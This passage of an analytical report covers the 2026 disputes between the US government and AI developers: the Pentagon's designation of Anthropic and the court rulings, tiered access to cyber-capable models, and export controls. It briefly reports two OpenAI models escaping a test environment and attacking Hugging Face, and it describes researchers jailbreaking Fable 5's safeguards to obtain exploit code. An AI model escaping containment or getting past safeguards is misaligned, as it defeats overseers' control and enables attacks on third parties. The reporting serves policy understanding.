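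Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and went further, declaring that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two designations, two courts

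The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, each with its own process for court review. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, but the August ruling against the Pentagon covered only one.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
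| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: set it aside | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or switch it off. To update Claude, the Pentagon has to replace it with a new model, which cloud providers and the department test first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

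Lin thought the government's conduct undermined that claim. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal determination, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government was also discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive work. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts lawfully.

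The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing possible financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. As Bot Mutiny summarized the opinion, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever, so it did not matter that Anthropic had no "kill switch". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. Any failure to give advance notice was harmless,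 because Anthropic had since put its case to the department and lost.

Lin's reasoning concerns the copy of Claude already on a Pentagon network, which Anthropic cannot access or change, while the D.C. Circuit majority's concerns the next version, which Anthropic will train as it sees fit. Both descriptions are accurate, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But under the majority's argument, any AI developer could become a supply-chain risk by refusing a use that the Pentagon wants, because every developer trains limits into its models.

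Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in dissent. The statute lists "manipulate" next to words like "sabotage", and she read all of them as covering deceptive, hostile acts, which would exclude a company openly stating its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking designation. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, also thought the ruling left contractors less certain of their legal position (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

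Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, also defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason not to buy from such a supplier, but a weaker one for keeping it out of other contractors' work, where it has not been asked to support combat.

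On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because the circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast, but the split panel makes a rehearing more plausible. The second designation stays in force until the court acts.

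### Eight companies for classified networks

On 1 May 2026, with both cases under way, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The eight companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection, and Oracle, which joined a few hours after the first announcement. The agreements cover IL6 and "IL7", which DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* took to mean top secret and other highly sensitive data.

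Michael said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". It had therefore signed up sellers of proprietary models, suppliers of open-source ones and companies that run the infrastructure.

The Department of War announced that the companies' products were for "lawful operational use". The phrase resembles the term that Anthropic had refused, and Hegseth's January order required such a term in every AI contract, so the agreements probably contain one. The announcement does not reproduce any contract language, so it is unclear whether any company negotiated safeguards alongside the term. OpenAI had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon in February, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, told DefenseScoop that the phrase "lawful operational use" was an acknowledgement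 of public anxiety about military AI.

The Pentagon did not disclose when the models would be available, or how much it was paying, if anything. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details. It was also unclear whether all eight companies had authorization for these networks. Breaking Defense described their products as approved, but the official text says only that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" them. The department did not answer DefenseScoop's questions about this.

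The legal form of the agreements is also unknown. The eight companies include all four JWCC vendors, so the Pentagon could have placed task orders with those four. It could also have built on the 2025 prototype agreements with Google and OpenAI. Neither the announcement nor the press coverage confirms either route.

### Moving classified work off Claude

Early in March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. The move was still unfinished on 10 September, when Michael told reporters that it was about 90% complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reported. The department had switched the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence data, months before. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools,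 and Prensa Libre ran the story in Guatemala as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using Mythos in the spring despite the ban. It is unclear whether Michael took that into account in his 90% figure.

Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. His account deserves some caution because he had led the fight against Anthropic and offered no test results. He was more persuasive in calling it a mistake to have depended on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading model can change within weeks. The move took about seven months from the designation, under a direct order and with other suppliers eager to step in. An office that has built its tools around one model should expect a similar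 wait if it has to change.

### New conditions for vendors

While the Anthropic litigation continued, officials and legislators were adding conditions for other vendors. GSA is the main civilian buyer. Its OneGov programme negotiates with software makers on behalf of the whole government, and its agreements include the August 2025 deal for Claude Gov. Such deals let a vendor reach many agencies at once, but GSA can also withdraw a product centrally. On 27 February it suspended all of Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI service for agencies. Lin later ruled that GSA and seven other civilian agencies had acted unlawfully in cutting Anthropic off.

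GSA was also rewriting its terms for buying large language models. By July 2026 contractors thought the draft had improved but wanted further changes, according to *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026). They had until 3 August to comment.

The Pentagon's own new requirements concern the content of a model's answers. In a memo of 20 October, it told defence buyers how to apply the administration's mandatory "unbiased AI" principles. Under a 2025 executive order, language models that agencies buy must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and stay politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

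*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memo. The office that wants the model uses the first to choose how much transparency to require. The second lists the documents bidders should supply, and the third puts the requirements into the contract. Buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The guidance allows for the fact that a reseller will usually know less about a model than its developer does, so two vendors offering the same model may submit quite different evidence. This process does not check whether a service is secure.

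A Senate bill would add continuing scrutiny of the companies themselves. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in the autumn of 2026. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. As Vincent described it in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), they would have to report on:

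- their security practices, and who has access to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- any theft, sabotage or unauthorized access
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took action unprompted.

Companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding the problem to be material.

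Michael feared that a supplier might secretly change its model. Regular reports on who can alter the weights would address that risk more directly than a ban on one company, and they would also cover suppliers that accept every lawful use. The Pentagon's method of valuing agreements would partly determine how many companies must file these reports. The 2025 agreements easily pass the $100 million threshold if their $200 million ceilings count, but may fall short if only money spent counts.

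## Developers restrict their strongest cyber models to verified users, 2025 to June 2026

As the Pentagon selected its AI suppliers, developers were deciding which customers could use their models for hacking. Attackers and defenders need much the same skills, because both have to find flaws in software before they can exploit or fix them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step towards a patch or an attack.

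A safeguard based only on wording has to treat every such request alike. Allowing them all helps some criminals, while blocking them all gets in the way of ordinary security work. OpenAI admitted that past restrictions had hindered people acting in good faith. To do better, a developer has to know something about who is asking and why.

OpenAI had held back a model before, in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to look for problems, but anyone could download each version once it was out, without being vetted.

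### "Asymmetry by Design"

In June 2025 the paper *Asymmetry by Design* set out a way to give defenders better AI tools than attackers, under the name "differential access". It describes three approaches, from the most open to the most restrictive:

- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available and may subsidize defenders who use them, or even publish the model for anyone to download.
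- **Manage Access** is for the middle range. The developer checks its customers and gives some of them more than others.
- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state's hackers. Only a few selected defenders get in.

The choice depends on the model's abilities, the developer's goal and the defenders the developer wants to reach. To rate the model's abilities, the paper uses a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state. A developer should use the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.

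The paper rates defenders on their maturity (how well they can use and protect a powerful tool) and their criticality (how much damage an attack on them would do). The maker of a major operating system scores high on both. A water utility may be just as critical but have hardly any security staff, so it badly needs the tool but might fail to keep it secure. For such cases, the paper suggests giving the utility's security firms and software suppliers access.

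One of its worked examples is close to what OpenAI later built. It concerns proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs that show a flaw can be used in an attack. They help defenders with hundreds of known flaws decide which to fix first, but criminals can build them into malware. Under the proposed scheme, classifiers block most users' requests for these exploits, but authorized researchers can get them if they prove who they are, log in with extra security and accept closer monitoring. A sample table of tiers goes further, allowing a middle group to write such exploits but not to plan an attack on a particular target.

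The paper also warns against restricting access too much. Determined states can steal a model or build their own, and if most defenders have never worked with a comparable model, they will be less prepared for an attack. Small organizations are likely to fall furthest behind. OpenAI made a similar argument the following spring.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that individuals could verify their identity by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which the identity-checking company Persona processed. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only part of the programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. Verified users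 still could not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

The programme grew quickly in April, a week after Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to sell openly. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised places for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could help users analyse a compiled program for malware or flaws without its source code. OpenAI reserved it for the highest tiers, starting with vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

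Customers who had arranged for OpenAI to keep no record of their requests could face limits on these models, because OpenAI wanted to see how people used them, especially through another company's platform. This is awkward for security firms, whose requests may describe weak points in a client's network, and *Asymmetry by Design* had predicted the conflict.

At first OpenAI did not offer GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Two days later, OpenAI announced in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that it had given the model to two government bodies for testing, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies that had signed up to the wider programme included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cloudflare and Oracle. Some of the first grants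 went to smaller specialists, such as Trail of Bits, which looks for flaws in software.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access at that point: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as penetration testing.

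OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a published flaw in widely used web software. When a user asked for a working exploit with instructions, ordinary GPT-5.5 would refuse, or a safeguard would stop the chat. The model might instead offer help with a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

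The next request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the verified defender, and suggested ways to check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tools and tested them successfully on the local test server. OpenAI had therefore separated its upper two levels at almost the same point as *Asymmetry by Design* had, between writing an exploit and using it on a named target.

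The second request included no proof that the user had permission to attack the website. At the top level, OpenAI relies mostly on what it knows about the account, using stronger verification, monitoring and limits on approved uses. A stolen account would therefore be valuable. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use a phishing-resistant login, and organizations could confirm that they already had one.

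OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5. It did not intend the new model to be much more capable, or expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test. GPT-5.5 therefore already had most of the same ability, but safeguards kept its customers from using it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that selected organizations would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic judged that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at this work and at exploiting the flaws. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and said it needed better safeguards before selling models of that class widely.

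According to the announcement, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, it had combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the computer. The software's developers had patched all these flaws before the announcement.

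Anthropic had eleven launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the networking or security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, which looks low compared with the credits, given how much work the findings created for volunteers.

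Anthropic published its first results on 22 May. The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

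On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It did not name the organizations, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported, citing sources, that the cloud-security company Netskope and the data-management company Rubrik were among them.

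By October the reported total was much larger. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software through October. More than 33,000 of them had so far received a high or critical rating. The Glasswing figures came from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate would be reliable only if the partners that did not answer found about as many flaws as those that did, and partners with little to report may have been less inclined to reply.

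Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws, as is normal in the industry, because publishing them would help attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that this amounted to "trust us" and found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

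Some evidence counts against his last point. The 271 flaws Mozilla found were over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, although it may also have searched harder the second time. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was not selling the model, reported that Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, though these test the ability to carry out attacks more than the ability to find new flaws.

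### One model, two products: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, but it released one a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered the technology fit for only a handful of organizations. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards, and they may have passed their last tests that week, but the 2 June announcement gave readers little reason to expect a release so soon.

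Anthropic released the new model as two products on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model but had different classifiers. At launch, Fable 5 passed all flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned a separate version for selected biology researchers.

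Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers broad and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests. They were active in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. That figure is an average across all customers, so a penetration tester could trigger the classifiers far more often than a novelist would.

Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Because the two products had the same price, a customer could not move from one to the other by paying more.

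Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any subject, but found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks entirely and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic on both products for 30 days, including business traffic.

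By this point Anthropic, much like OpenAI, was selling a strong model widely, blocking its riskiest uses, and lifting the blocks for customers it trusted. A US government directive interrupted access to both products later that month.

### Broad access or a small group first

In April the two companies had sounded further apart. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. OpenAI wanted to admit people by objective criteria, such as verified identity, and to automate the checks over time. Attackers were already experimenting with AI, and they did not target only the customers of large companies. OpenAI argued that trusted access would let defenders "move faster than adversaries can adapt", in a statement reported in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*.

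Anthropic argued for limiting access to a small group because it thought nobody could yet stop people from misusing such a model, so admitting the wrong customer could do a great deal of harm. A small group could also protect many people, because so many products depend on the same software. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organizations without access to Mythos. The group's advantage would also be temporary, since Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

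The companies may have disagreed partly because their models differed. OpenAI believed its existing safeguards were good enough for broad deployment of its models at the time, whereas Anthropic had just built a model that it considered a large advance in hacking ability. *Asymmetry by Design* calls for giving fewer users access to more dangerous models, so by that standard both companies could have been right about their own models.

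In practice OpenAI was also cautious with its most permissive models. Five of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) had also signed up with OpenAI by mid-April. The difference between the two approaches mattered more to everyone else. A freelance researcher could show OpenAI an ID and get fewer refusals on its existing models. Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos Preview, but other organizations had no systematic way to do so, and many spent two months lobbying for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

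Axios also noted that selective access was good business for both companies, which could present their models as formidable while still selling them. Their decisions also affected competition among security firms, since a firm with access might find flaws that its rivals could not. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large projects of this kind. *Asymmetry by Design* likewise discussed having a third party vet applicants, for instance when an applicant competes with the developer.

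Anthropic also expected a need for wider access in the long run, writing in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. The best evidence on whether they do comes from open-source software, where Anthropic scans the code itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers. Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith relayed the early counts from Anthropic's dashboard to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the later counts come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

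| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23 a week. Anthropic had reviewed only a small part of what its models found. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 94% as real, but the 94% includes flaws already reported by others and some that maintainers would not consider worth fixing.

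In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people responsible for patching were overloaded. Some of them had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, because all 1,596 were well past 90 days by November. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no patch. But 1,129 of them had been sent without independent review, so some may not have needed one.

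VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was harsher. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and only 15 new ones since September. The ledger probably lags, since the dashboard counted 629 patches on the same date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the criticism with Anthropic's own figures and concluded that only part of it was justified.

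VulnCheck also reported that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That is weak evidence against Glasswing, because the project aims to help defenders fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The results from curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, are more worrying. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner, rated six as low severity and had yet to decide on the other nine. This is only one project, and the scanner leaves more of the checking to maintainers, but they still spent time on reports they ended up rejecting.

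Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by the same date. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic attributed the difference to businesses fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Most of Glasswing's partners can also fix their own code, but KIberblick notes that outsiders can't count the repairs they make quietly. The number of serious flaws that large organizations publish is an indirect sign of repairs, because vendors often publish a flaw together with its fix. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked 21 of these organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. It found that they published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 as in the record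 month before the Mythos announcement, so repairs probably rose too. Epoch AI cautions that people may also have been looking harder. Several of the 21 had access to models from both companies, so the increase doesn't show which approach worked better.

OpenAI's approach is harder to test. In April OpenAI reported that its scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 high- and critical-severity flaws. Codex Security is separate from Trusted Access, so the figure is weak evidence of what verified users achieved with the more permissive models. It does fit the pattern seen with Claude Security, where a widely sold tool leads to many repairs when its users can change the code.

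The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's argument where companies maintain their own software. The argument is much weaker for volunteer-run projects, because giving more people a powerful bug-finder would mostly send more reports to the same few maintainers. Anthropic limited access to a small group, but its own scans still produced reports much faster than volunteers could handle them. None of these figures measures misuse, the main reason for keeping the group small.

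Rivals would have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027, according to Anthropic's June forecast. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the reported flaws that had no known patch in November.

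## The US government gains a place in the release sequence, June to November 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who got their strongest cyber models first. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to give the government such models before any other outside user and to choose the next users together with officials. By the end of the month, before this procedure had been set up, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

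### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber work, and to set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

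Unlike an impact level, this designation depends on what a model can do, and only on its cyber ability. The ability to help design a pathogen would not qualify a model for it.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
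- work with the government to select those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* follows that wording. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead. The public may have to wait much longer than that, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners have exclusive access.

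Trusted partners are supposed to help secure critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of these organisations are in much the same position as the water utility in *Asymmetry by Design*.

The order's section on frontier models cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section. The order's general provisions leave agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

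### The sequence for an invented model

Suppose a developer called Harrow is building a model called Kestrel, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If Harrow volunteers for every step, the release might go like this.

| Date | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Harrow asks whether Kestrel is likely to be covered | How soon the government must answer |
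| 10 February | The NSA director designates Kestrel after the classified tests | How much of the assessment Harrow may see |
| 1 March | Government access begins | What officials may do with the model |
| During March | Harrow and officials choose the trusted partners | Who decides if they disagree |
| 31 March | The partners get Kestrel | How long they have it before everyone else |
| 12 May | Harrow releases Kestrel generally | Whether officials have a say over the date |

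Harrow could skip any of the government's steps. The order has no step at which officials approve or refuse a release, so if they found in March that Kestrel could shut down a power grid, they would have to persuade Harrow to wait or find another law that let them stop the release.

The sequence also starts from a planned release, and nothing in the order restricts a developer's internal use of a model before then. Harrow's own engineers might have been using Kestrel since January. This gap looked more serious after an incident in July that involved at least one unreleased model. Two of OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, where an analysis counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

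### The export-control directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the ban included its foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

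Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking addresses or where companies were registered would not have been enough, since an American firm may well employ foreigners.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. The researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. Reuters later obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays Reuters's account that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited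 the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that if a narrow bypass like this one justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

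Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the tests are a strong answer to the Amazon report. They do less to address the wider worry about future bypasses. Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and officials who had just seen one set of safeguards fail could not know how far the next bypass would go. The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

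### The legal basis

The letter was an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, under the export regulations, lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

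Mayer Brown thought the use of both powers was new. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. The military intelligence rule applies to named countries, but the directive covered foreigners of every nationality.

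Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. The department's published opinions support that argument, at least on remote access. But the controls lasted only 18 days, so a court had little time to rule.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, so Anthropic could restore the model to selected US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. For a few days, those organizations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, the more restricted version. This arrangement makes some sense because the government knew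 who the Mythos users were.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Other Glasswing members had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with officials.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Another part of the department had banned the model because the old safeguards failed.

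Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for government tests, and quickly share reports of serious jailbreaks. Some of this built on nearly two years of joint testing. The announcement does not show how much Anthropic would have offered without the directive.

Lutnick described the outcome differently in a post reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

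### The limited release of GPT-5.6

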